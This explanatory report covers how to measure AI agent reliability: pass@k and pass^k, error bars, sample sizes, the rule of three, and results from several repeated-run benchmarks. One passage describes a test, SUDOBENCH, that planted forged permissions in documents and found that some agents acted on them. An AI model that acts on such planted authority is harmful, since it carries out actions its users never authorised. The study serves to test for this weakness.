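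pass^2 also connects these metrics to the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, since the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks equals 4 × pass^2 − 4 × pass@1 + 1. They put the observed success rate from five runs straight into the square, however, and this has the same upward bias as the shortcut for pass^k. A task that is a pure coin flip should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Using the subset estimate of pass^2 would remove the bias.

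### The original τ-bench result

The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of single runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. The agent was certainly erratic, because its pass^8 would have stayed at 61% if it had been like agent B. Many readers take the size of the fall as a sign of how erratic it was.

But if every task had been equally hard for the agent, as for agent A, its pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure was about twelve times higher, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty, and the agent must have been close to perfect on some of them. Yao and colleagues observed such differences directly in another model, GPT-4 Turbo, which they ran more than 40 times on each retail task while building the benchmark. Its success rates varied widely across tasks.

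The two published figures don't determine how much the agent's chance of success varied between tasks. An agent that always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and has a 48% chance on the rest would have a pass^1 of 61% and a pass^8 of 25%. An agent with a 91% chance on half the tasks and a 31% chance on the other half would score 61% and 24%. A company could safely hand over the tasks that the first agent always gets right, but the second agent has no such tasks.

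Some of the differences came from the benchmark. In one batch of GPT-4o runs, Yao and colleagues traced 4 of 40 failures to a typo or an ambiguity in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then fixed. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* results page lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults, such as wrong answer keys, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A task that no agent can pass limits both pass@k and pass^k, and makes any agent look more like agent B. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a task a leading model fails 100 times out of 100 is more likely to be broken than too hard for the model.

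### Choosing between them

pass@k is the right measure when something can reliably pick out a successful run. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. Their results show how much depends on the oracle. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval in one attempt, and 77.5% when the unit tests could choose among 100. When they instead chose the program to which the model itself gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Without the tests, 100 attempts produced only about a sixth of the improvement that pass@100 promised. Real checkers usually fall somewhere between these two, and an imperfect one also lets some wrong answers through.

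For pass@k to be a useful measure, failed attempts must also be harmless. A coding agent can discard nine bad patches and submit the tenth, but a refund agent that pays the wrong customer can't start again from the same state, even if a perfect checker detects the mistake immediately.

pass^k is the right measure when every run reaches a user and the same job keeps coming back. Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar line between agents whose work a person reviews before it takes effect and agents that act alone. They point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may make a good assistant but be unacceptable unattended. The job itself can often supply a value for k. If an agent runs a company's payroll every month, pass^12 is the chance of a year without a failure. With a success probability of 99% it is 89%, and with 95% it is 54%.

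Pass@1 is enough to calculate the expected number of failures. Over 1,000 requests drawn from the same mix of tasks, agents A and B will each fail about 400 times. Anthropic notes that in coding, too, people often care most about whether the first attempt works.

The choice of metric also affects how developers set up the agent. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps if only one has to work. A developer who tunes an agent for pass@k may therefore make it less reliable for users who run it only once.

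### Objections to pass^k

One objection to pass^k is that the choice of k is arbitrary and can change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent X has an 80% chance of success on every task, while agent Y always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. At k = 3, agent X leads by 0.51 to 0.50. At k = 4, agent Y leads by 0.50 to 0.41, and at k = 8 its score is about three times agent X's. Yet agent Y fails half the time and agent X only a fifth of the time, so most companies would rather have agent X. A pass^k score reported without pass@1 can therefore be misleading.

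Benchmarks that grade work on a scale require another arbitrary choice, the score that counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets it at 0.75 and checks how its pass^3 ranking changes at other values. The order of the agents hardly changes at 0.70 or 0.80. At 0.90, the Kendall correlation with the original ranking drops to 0.74 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones), so about one pair of agents in eight switches order.

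Another objection is that even a good agent's pass^k falls as k grows. It approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails, which may well be small for most agents. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each task scores 42% at k = 3 and 6% at k = 10. The steep fall helps to compare very good agents. Success probabilities of 99% and 99.9% are hard to tell apart on a chart of pass@1, but they give a pass^100 of 37% and 90%. However, measuring pass^100 takes at least 100 runs of every task.

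pass@k has the same problem in reverse. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the one on unit tests, gave language models probability problems whose test set had only 30 possible answers. After 8,192 attempts per problem, even the model without special training reached a pass@k of 100%. It had enough attempts to guess every answer.

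*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) describes requiring all k runs to succeed as stringent and proposes G-Pass@k, which requires only a chosen share of them to succeed. If six of ten runs succeed and k = 3, the chance that at least two of three runs drawn from the ten succeed is 80/120, or 0.67, which lies between the pass^3 of 0.17 and the pass@3 of 0.97. This keeps the score from collapsing towards zero, but the evaluator must now choose the required share as well as k.

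The hardest objection to settle is that pass^k treats predictable and erratic failures differently. Agents A and B fail equally often, but agent B, which always fails on the same tasks, scores 35 times higher at k = 8. Rabanser and colleagues defend this kind of preference, arguing that an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is far easier to manage because developers can debug those tasks or route them to people. That is true once someone knows which tasks they are. Until then, agent B's failures surprise users as much as agent A's do, and a customer who requests one of those tasks will never get help, however often they try. When a good checker is available and failures are harmless, agent A is clearly better because only it gains from retries.

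pass^k is also nearly blind to progress on hard tasks. At k = 8, a task with a 50% chance of success contributes 0.004, hardly more than a task that the agent always fails. Going from never to half the time adds almost nothing to the score, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.57. A team that uses only pass^k to judge its work would have little reason to attempt anything the agent can't already nearly do.

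### Reporting the whole distribution

The evaluator can answer most of these objections by publishing the agent's success rate on each task. Suppose the company picks 20 bugs and runs its agent ten times on each.

| Successes in 10 runs | Number of bugs | pass^3 for each | pass@3 for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

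The averages are 0.66 for pass@1, 0.51 for pass^3 and 0.78 for pass@3. The first two columns are more useful than any of these averages. The company can try the agent unattended on bugs like the first eight, add a check and a retry for the next eight, and find out whether the last four are too hard or have faulty tests. Readers can also use those two columns to calculate pass^k or pass@k for any other k up to ten.

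Dragoi and colleagues turn such a table into a curve. For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, they plot Cover@τ, the share of tasks with a success probability of at least τ. In the example Cover@0.5 is 80%, Cover@0.8 is 60% and Cover@1 is 40%. The area under the curve equals pass@1. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of the curve:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ.

The same argument works for pass^k. Since pᵏ is the integral of kτᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to p, averaging over tasks gives

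pass^k = ∫₀¹ kτᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ.

The weights explain why the two metrics can differ so much. At k = 8, half of pass@8's weight falls on thresholds below 8%, while half of pass^8's weight falls on thresholds above 92%. As a result, pass@8 mostly measures how many tasks the agent can do at all, pass^8 mostly measures how many it completes almost every time, and neither depends much on the middle of the curve.

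The curve can also show differences that an average hides. On a set of integration problems, Dragoi and colleagues found that a model trained with GRPO had a slightly higher pass@1 than one trained with PPO, 59.7% against 57.9%. But the PPO model solved 56% of the problems in at least four out of five attempts, while the GRPO model did so for only 49%.

Milletarì and Kundu compared the open model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after additional reinforcement learning, using the business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability*. On 104 banking tasks, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%. It rose on 69 of the tasks, stayed the same on 7 and fell on 28. A company that relied on one of those 28 tasks could not have told from the average that its results might be getting worse. Across all the business scenarios, pass@20 barely changed while pass^k rose, so the training mostly made the agent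 more consistent on tasks it could already do.

Chance alone makes success rates differ between tasks, so a table of them still needs careful reading. Agent A has the same success probability on every task, but if it ran ten times on each of 100 tasks, about five tasks would show three or fewer successes and about five would show nine or ten. An evaluator might conclude that the first group was hard and the second easy. With few runs, the observed spread exaggerates the real differences between tasks.

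Perfect scores need similar caution. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in ten out of ten runs about 35% of the time. The subset formula then puts its pass^8 at 100%, but the true value is 43%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends Bayesian estimates of the success probability instead. If an evaluator starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, the estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes in ten runs. The Bayesian method also gives a range of plausible values around that estimate.

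To compare two versions of an agent, the evaluator should match their results task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* does this with two standard tests. McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that went from solved in every run to failed in at least one with the number that went the other way. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the change in each task's success count, so it can also detect an improvement from two successes in ten runs to seven, which pass^8 would miss.

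## How many tasks and runs a reliability claim needs

The company's test of 20 bugs, with ten runs on each, gave an average success rate of 66%. The company might use that figure to choose between two agents, or to promise a customer that the agent rarely fails. A few hundred tasks are enough to detect a difference of several percentage points between agents, but showing that failures are rare takes thousands, and no affordable test is large enough to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

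### Two sources of error in an average

A benchmark average can be wrong because the agent was lucky or unlucky in its runs, or because the tasks were easier or harder than usual. Suppose the agent attempts each of M tasks in N independent runs, and its success probability on task i is pᵢ. The observed success rate on that task then has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N.

Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the tasks the evaluator cares about, and let B be the variance of pᵢ between those tasks. The observed rate on a randomly chosen task then has variance B from the choice of task, plus W/N on average from the luck of the runs. Averaging over M independently chosen tasks divides the total by M, as Milletarì and Kundu show in detail:

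variance of the benchmark average = (B + W/N) / M.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. More runs reduce only the W/N term, whereas more tasks reduce both terms.

For the 20 bugs, W is pass@1 minus pass^2, which is 0.091. The observed success rates vary between bugs with a variance of 0.150, and subtracting W/10 leaves 0.141 for B.

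| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bugs, 1 run each | 20 | 10.8 points |
| 20 bugs, 10 runs each | 200 | 8.7 points |
| 20 bugs, unlimited runs | unlimited | 8.4 points |
| 200 bugs, 1 run each | 200 | 3.4 points |

With ten runs on each of 20 bugs, the 95% interval is about 49% to 83%, and more runs on the same bugs would hardly narrow it. Spreading the 200 runs over 200 bugs would have given an interval less than half as wide.

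If the company only wants to know how well the agent does on these 20 bugs, B drops out of the formula. The standard error is then √(0.091/200), or 2.1 points, and more runs can make it as small as the company likes. The agent's 66% success rate therefore has a margin of error of 4 points for these bugs and 17 points for bugs like them.

People often treat every run as a separate task, which makes the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks whose success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 0.48, with a correctly calculated standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 tasks gave 0.025, about a third of that. More runs per task make the mistake worse. With 100 runs per task, the wrong method would give about 0.011, while the correct one gives about 0.065.

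Real agents' success rates also vary a lot between tasks. METR reports that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed tasks, B was 0.167 and W was 0.083. METR's six runs per task would then cut the variance of the average by 28% compared with one run per task, and unlimited runs would cut it by only 33%.

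Repeated runs make more sense when tasks are expensive to write. If a new task costs t and a run costs r, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

N = √((W/B) × (t/r)).

If it costs $200 to write and check a task and $5 to run the agent, the best choice for the bug-fixing agent is about five runs per task. If the tasks already exist and are free, the best choice is one run per task on as many tasks as possible. Measuring pass^k still takes at least k runs on each task, regardless of cost.

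The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. If 200 bugs come from 20 repositories, ten from each, an agent that struggles with one repository may fail most of its bugs. If the correlation between results on bugs in the same repository is 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be for unrelated bugs, so the 200 bugs give about as much precision as 71 unrelated ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that Miller's 2024 report for Anthropic recommends standard errors that account for such clusters.

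### Error bars for pass^k and pass@k

The subset formulas for pass^k and pass@k give an estimate for each task but not its error. Milletarì and Kundu derive exact variances for both. For pass^k on one task with success probability p, the variance is

Σ P(r) × (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ), summed over r = 1 to k,

where P(r) = C(k, r) × C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k).

The variance formula comes from comparing two batches of k runs, each drawn from the N runs on the task. P(r) is the chance that the batches have exactly r runs in common. Together they then contain 2k − r different runs, so every run in both batches succeeds with probability p²ᵏ⁻ʳ, compared with p²ᵏ if the batches had no runs in common. The variance is the difference between these two probabilities, averaged over all pairs of batches. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance of pass@k.

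If an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task, its true pass^3 is 0.51. With 10 runs, the standard error is 0.25, so the estimate is almost useless for that one task. The standard error falls to 0.17 with 20 runs and 0.08 with 100. The same 10 runs measure pass@3 much more precisely, with a standard error of only 0.02 on a true value of 0.99.

The standard error formula uses the true success rate p, which the evaluator has to estimate with the observed success rate. If every run succeeded, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty.

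The standard error is easier to calculate for a whole benchmark. The evaluator calculates the metric for each task, then divides the standard deviation of those values by √M, where M is the number of tasks. For the 20 bugs, this gives a standard error of 0.09 for pass@1 and pass@3, and 0.10 for pass^3. These errors are large mainly because there are only 20 bugs.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

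Two agents usually find many of the same tasks hard. If both attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. The variance of the difference is

(variance between tasks of pᵢ − qᵢ + (W₁ + W₂)/N) / M,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two agents' success probabilities on task i, and W₁ and W₂ are their values of W.

Suppose two versions of the bug-fixing agent each have the B and W found above, and their success probabilities correlate at 0.9 across bugs. The table gives the standard error of the difference between their scores when each version attempts 100 bugs.

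| Runs per bug | Different bugs for each version | Same bugs for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 5.5 points | 2.2 points |

Comparing agents on the same bugs removes most of the error that comes from choosing the bugs. Most of the remaining error comes from chance variation between runs, so repeating runs helps much more when comparing agents than when measuring a single agent's score.

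The published standard error for a comparison may cover only part of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after training on 104 banking tasks, with 20 runs per task, and reported that the success rate rose by 14.5 points with a standard error of 1.2. A calculation from their other figures shows that random variation between runs alone would give a standard error of about 1.2 points. The reported error therefore applies only to those 104 tasks. The error for banking tasks in general must be larger, because the effect of training varied widely from task to task.

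### How far single-run scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature on the full benchmark ten times. For each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. One agent averaged 31.4%, with scores ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer who got its worst score before changing a prompt and its best score afterwards would see a 3.6-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

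They also calculated how many times each agent must go through the benchmark to detect a difference of Δ points:

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 passes through the benchmark and a 1-point difference takes 36. Since each pass has 500 tasks, that is 4,500 or 18,000 runs per agent.

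This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. If the gap between two agents' success probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of 0.2/√500, or about 0.9 percentage points, no matter how many times the agents run each task. Enough runs could therefore establish a 1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified that doesn't hold on other GitHub issues.

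Single runs can be adequate when the effect is large. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry out a request when the user or a document's author has the authority to make it, and refuse the same request when that authority is missing. An agent passes a pair of scenarios only if it handles both correctly. The main results come from one run of each scenario. As a check, Siu and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times with five models, 27,000 runs in all, and split the results into 60 groups of 45 pairs. Single-run scores for these groups differed from the five-run averages by 3.0 points on average. This slightly understates the difference because each run is part of the average it is compared with. Correcting for this gives about 3.4 points.

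The main effect they found was far larger than that. In one family of scenarios, telling the model what the current session permitted raised the average score from 4.9% to 51.8%. Chance variation between runs could not have caused that increase. The small number of scenarios was the bigger weakness, since with 45 pairs a score of 50% has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The check gives much less support to small differences between individual models.

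*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents 32 scientific programs to speed up and scored them by the share of running time saved. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.2% and Hy4-Preview 45.2%. Over three runs of the benchmark, their scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points, respectively. The difference in score between one run of each agent would therefore have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a 2-point lead is very weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better.

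To compare agents, Liu and colleagues used the bootstrap: they repeatedly drew 32 tasks at random from their 32, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap between agents each time. This put Claude Opus 5.5 between 0.1 and 18.2 points ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, but could not distinguish any two adjacent agents further down the ranking. Liu and colleagues say the intervals cover only variation between tasks. But with one run per task, the observed differences between tasks already include the luck of each run. The intervals therefore cover that luck too, except for anything that affected all of an agent's runs at once.

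### The rule of three

To show that an agent rarely fails, an evaluator can run it n times and count the failures. If each run fails with probability f, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − f)ⁿ. The evaluator wants the largest f that a clean test doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, which is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0. For small f, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so

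f ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. With 300 such runs, the limit is 1%, and showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

With few runs, the bound is weak. Siu and colleagues placed false permissions in documents to see whether agents would act on them. Six of the ten models never did so in 15 attempts at each of two types of forgery. For each type, the true rate could still be as high as 18.1% by the exact calculation (20% by the rule of three), so they do not call these models robust.

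A test can also allow for some failures, if the evaluator fixes the number in advance.

| Failures in the test | Runs to show 99% | Runs to show 99.9% | Runs to show 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

An agent has to be much more reliable than the claim states to have a good chance of passing the test. An agent that fails once in 3,000 runs on average easily meets a 99.9% requirement, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. At one failure in 10,000 runs, the chance is 74%. Testers shouldn't restart the count after each failure and stop at the first 3,000 consecutive successes, because a much worse agent would eventually achieve that too.

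### What the rule assumes

The rule of three assumes independent runs, and repeated runs on the same task aren't independent evidence about other tasks. Suppose the company makes 30 runs on each of 100 bugs and all 3,000 succeed. If the agent always fails on 1% of bugs, there is a 37% chance that none of those bugs is among the 100. With 100 tasks, the rule gives an upper bound of only 3% on the share of bugs the agent always fails on. To support a claim of 99.9%, the company needs one run on each of 3,000 different bugs.

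The tasks must also match the operational profile. If 2% of real requests are of a kind the test left out, the agent might fail on all of them, and its true failure rate could be 2.1% even after 3,000 test runs without a failure.

The agent must also stay the same. A new model, a reworded prompt or an extra tool may introduce failures that the earlier runs couldn't have shown. Strictly, the count goes back to zero after every change, so a company that updates its agent every two weeks would need 3,000 new runs each time. Many changes are harmless, but people have to judge which ones, because the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

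At this level of reliability, grading errors matter as much as agent failures. If the grader detects only half of the failures, 3,000 runs with no detected failures provide only as much evidence as 1,500 perfectly graded ones. If it wrongly fails one good run in 1,000, even a perfect agent will show about three failures in 3,000 runs, and someone will have to investigate each one.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

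In 1993, two papers argued that testing cannot establish the reliability that some software needs. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that flies aircraft, where a typical requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take about 340 years.

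Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid so much testing. They concluded that fitting a trend to the failures found so far and extrapolating it would still take far more testing than anyone can do. Another method is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and confirming that joint failures are so rare would take as much testing as the method was meant to avoid.

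Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian argument. They showed that someone who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of surviving another t hours. They accepted that a program might well be reliable enough, but argued that nobody could know this from any feasible amount of testing.

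### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians reply that evaluators seldom start with no knowledge. They may have results from an earlier version of the agent or from similar agents, and they can combine these with the results of the new test. The prior is their belief about the success probability before the test, and the posterior is their belief after it.

The simplest version treats every success probability as equally likely beforehand. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs are all clean is

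(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be free of failures is almost exactly 50%, which matches Littlewood and Strigini's result. The evaluator can be 99% sure only that the next 30 runs will be free of failures.

A stronger prior reduces the number of test runs needed, but only by the number of clean runs it assumes. If earlier experience counts as 2,000 clean runs, the company needs 1,000 more for a 99.9% claim instead of 3,000. Someone must then justify the 2,000, and for a claim of one failure in a billion, nearly all of the confidence would have to come from the prior. An engineer might argue from the design of a small conventional program that it contains no faults, but it is hard to see how anyone could argue this about a language model.

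Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a more elaborate Bayesian method, HIP-LLM (hierarchical imprecise probability). It estimates the chance that a model will complete the next n tasks without a failure, for a given operational profile. The method divides work into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It treats the success probabilities in related subdomains as coming from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's average and spread from the data. The estimate for a subdomain with few results therefore also uses results from related subdomains.

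The method is called "imprecise" because the assessor gives a range of priors instead of choosing one. For example, an assessor might expect a success rate between 80% and 90% and hold that belief about as strongly as 30 to 100 test results would justify. The method calculates an answer for many priors in the range and reports the lowest and highest answers. This makes it harder to hide an optimistic assumption inside a single number.

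In a simulation with 1,900 tasks and a true success rate of 58.6%, HIP-LLM's central estimate ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, depending on the prior. A basic Bayesian model with a single neutral prior gave 57.8%. The prior hardly mattered with this much data, so the simulation is a weak test for claims of 99.9% reliability or more based on few or no failures, where priors matter most.

HIP-LLM also needs independent results, so it covers only tasks that start in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the effect of carrying a long conversation over from one task to the next, but they represented it by raising the success rate on one set of questions from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%. That lowers how often failures happen but doesn't make them cluster, and clustered failures would do more to undermine this kind of claim.

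### Whether cheap parallel runs avoid the limit

Agents are much easier to test than aircraft. A company can run 1,000 identical copies at once, and none of them wears out or hurts anyone in a test environment. If a run takes an hour and costs $2, then 3,000 runs take three hours and cost $6,000. A 99.99% claim takes 30,000 runs, which cost $60,000. So for short tasks that a program can grade, companies can now demonstrate levels of reliability that would once have taken years to show.

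Running tasks in parallel still doesn't make it practical to verify a failure rate of one in a billion, because three billion runs at $2 each would cost $6 billion. Even for a claim of 99.9% reliability, the runs may cost less than finding 3,000 different, representative tasks with reliable graders. If a person must spend 30 minutes checking each result, the checking alone takes 1,500 hours.

Runs on the same afternoon also share the same model service and the same versions of every website and tool. If the service has one bad day in 100 and the test falls on a good one, all 3,000 runs can succeed without giving any information about the bad day. For failures of this kind, the sample size is the number of days tested, and by the rule of three it takes about 300 days of testing without a bad one to show that fewer than 1% are bad.

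Parallel runs also don't help much when the real environment reacts to the agent. Simulated customers may never do the odd thing that a real customer does once a year. An attacker looks for inputs that make the agent fail, so a failure rate on randomly chosen inputs is weak evidence about the risk of an attack.

### Why METR stops at 80%

METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80% but not 99%, and gives several reasons. An accurate 99% horizon would need many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, because agents reach 99% only on tasks well below their limits, and short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices of method, including the shape of the fitted curve.

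A broken task distorts the measured success rate more when the agent is very reliable. Suppose METR had 30 very short tasks and ran each one six times. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about 2 of the 180 runs. If one of the tasks were broken and no agent could pass it, that task would add six failures, about three times as many as the agent's own mistakes, and the measured success rate would fall to about 96%. For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, the same broken task would lower the score by less than 2 points.

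METR expects the 99% figure to follow a similar trend to the other two, since those have grown at much the same rate. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but a company that needs 99% reliability would still have to test for it. A shortage of tasks also limits METR's estimates at long task lengths. In May 2026 it added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks.

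### Sizes for three typical claims

The sizes below are for 95% confidence. The comparison uses the values of B and W from the 20 bugs, a correlation of 0.9 between versions and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A company with its own pilot data should replace these values, since the number of tasks needed can change severalfold.

| Claim | Tasks and runs | Total runs | Main conditions |
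|---|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds on about 65% of tasks like these, give or take 5 points | 350 tasks, once each | 350 | The tasks are a random sample of the real work |
| The new version's success rate is 5 points higher than the old one's | 660 tasks, once with each version; or 200 tasks, five times with each | 1,320 or 2,000 | Both versions attempt the same tasks |
| The agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 different tasks, once each, with no failures; or 4,700 with one failure | 3,000 or 4,700 | The tasks match real use, the agent doesn't change, failures don't share a cause, and the grader makes almost no mistakes |

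## What studies of repeated runs have found

In 2026, several groups ran agents 3 to 20 times on each task and published how often the results agreed. The best current models repeat their successes far more often than weaker ones do, but in each of the three largest studies, the leading agent failed at least once on more than a fifth of the tasks.

### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models on 100 everyday tasks, such as picking a restaurant that suits a group or checking freight charges. The tasks are modelled on requests people had sent to AI assistants. An agent starts with a folder of messy and sometimes contradictory files, and it passes only if it meets every criterion for the task, usually seven or eight. About half the criteria concern safety, such as keeping private details out of a reply.

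The study paired 19 models with five harnesses, leaving out one pairing, for a total of 94 combinations. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings, which control how much the model reasons, for a total of 84,600 attempts in the December version. Smaller totals refer to the November version, which covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, or to the 20 tasks chosen for public release, which account for 16,920 of the December attempts.

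On average, 42.9% of attempts succeeded. At least one of three attempts succeeded in 59.9% of cases, and all three did in 26.5%. The table shows results for some of the models, averaged over harnesses and effort settings. The last column gives the share of attempts that failed at least one safety criterion.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
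| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

Dividing pass^3 by pass@1 gives the chance that, if one attempt succeeded, the other two did as well. That chance is 79% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 63% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 45% for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra's average combines scores that varied widely with effort, from 50.5% at the lowest setting to 66.4% at the highest, where it beat every other model.

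The harness can affect repeatability more than the average. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 65.3% of single attempts in the Hermes harness and 63.0% in Claude Code, but it passed all three attempts in 53.0% of cases with Hermes and 44.7% with Claude Code. With 100 tasks, some of that gap could be luck. Averaged over models, the five harnesses scored within 2.5 points of one another, but for a typical model, the best and worst harnesses were 8.3 points apart.

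Strict grading lowers all of these numbers. On the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts picked the right place, but only 220 passed. Of the rest, 518 failed only because they didn't name the files they had relied on. An AI judge graded 90 of the 100 tasks. People who checked a sample of its decisions disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. Random grading errors make an agent look less consistent than it is. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of criteria and each task had seven, a perfect agent would pass 87% of single attempts but would pass all three attempts at a task only 65% of the time.

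Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion, but these failures don't measure harm. The most common failure was a plan that didn't account for a child's school pickup. It occurred in 646 of 846 attempts at one task, and an agent could fail that criterion just by not mentioning the pickup.

### CRM-Agent-Bench

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), by researchers at the business software company Salesforce, reports the highest scores. Its 555 tasks involve customer records in areas such as retail, travel and payments. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent must make the right changes and no others. Sixteen systems each attempted every task three times.

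Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in every round. It averaged 85.5% and passed 434 tasks (78.2%) all three times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed 62.6% of them all three times.

The agent passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 15 tasks went from pass to fail and another 15 from fail to pass. Its score rose by 2.9 points between the first and second rounds, as much as the gap between first and eighth place in the first round.

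### Thinkingbox

Twenty runs per task give much more information about individual tasks than three do. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, mostly by researchers at Microsoft, introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business workflows such as changing a booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. A run passes only if the final database exactly matches the expected one, and 30 tasks also have requirements for the agent's reply. Crashes and service errors count as failures.

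The researchers tested 18 models. For five of them, the table shows how many tasks each model passed in every run, in some runs and in none.

| Model | Success in single runs | All 20 runs | Some runs | No runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

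GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.36% of single runs and passed 25.25% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed about 0.02% of the tasks in all 20 runs. Its failures are therefore heavily concentrated in particular tasks.

Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same single-run success rate as GPT-5.4, but it had almost twice as many tasks that it passed in every run. Its failures were also even more concentrated in particular tasks. The 106 tasks it never passed account for 62% of its failed runs, compared with 26% for the 45 tasks GPT-5.4 never passed. Most of Opus 5's failures would therefore recur if someone ran the task again.

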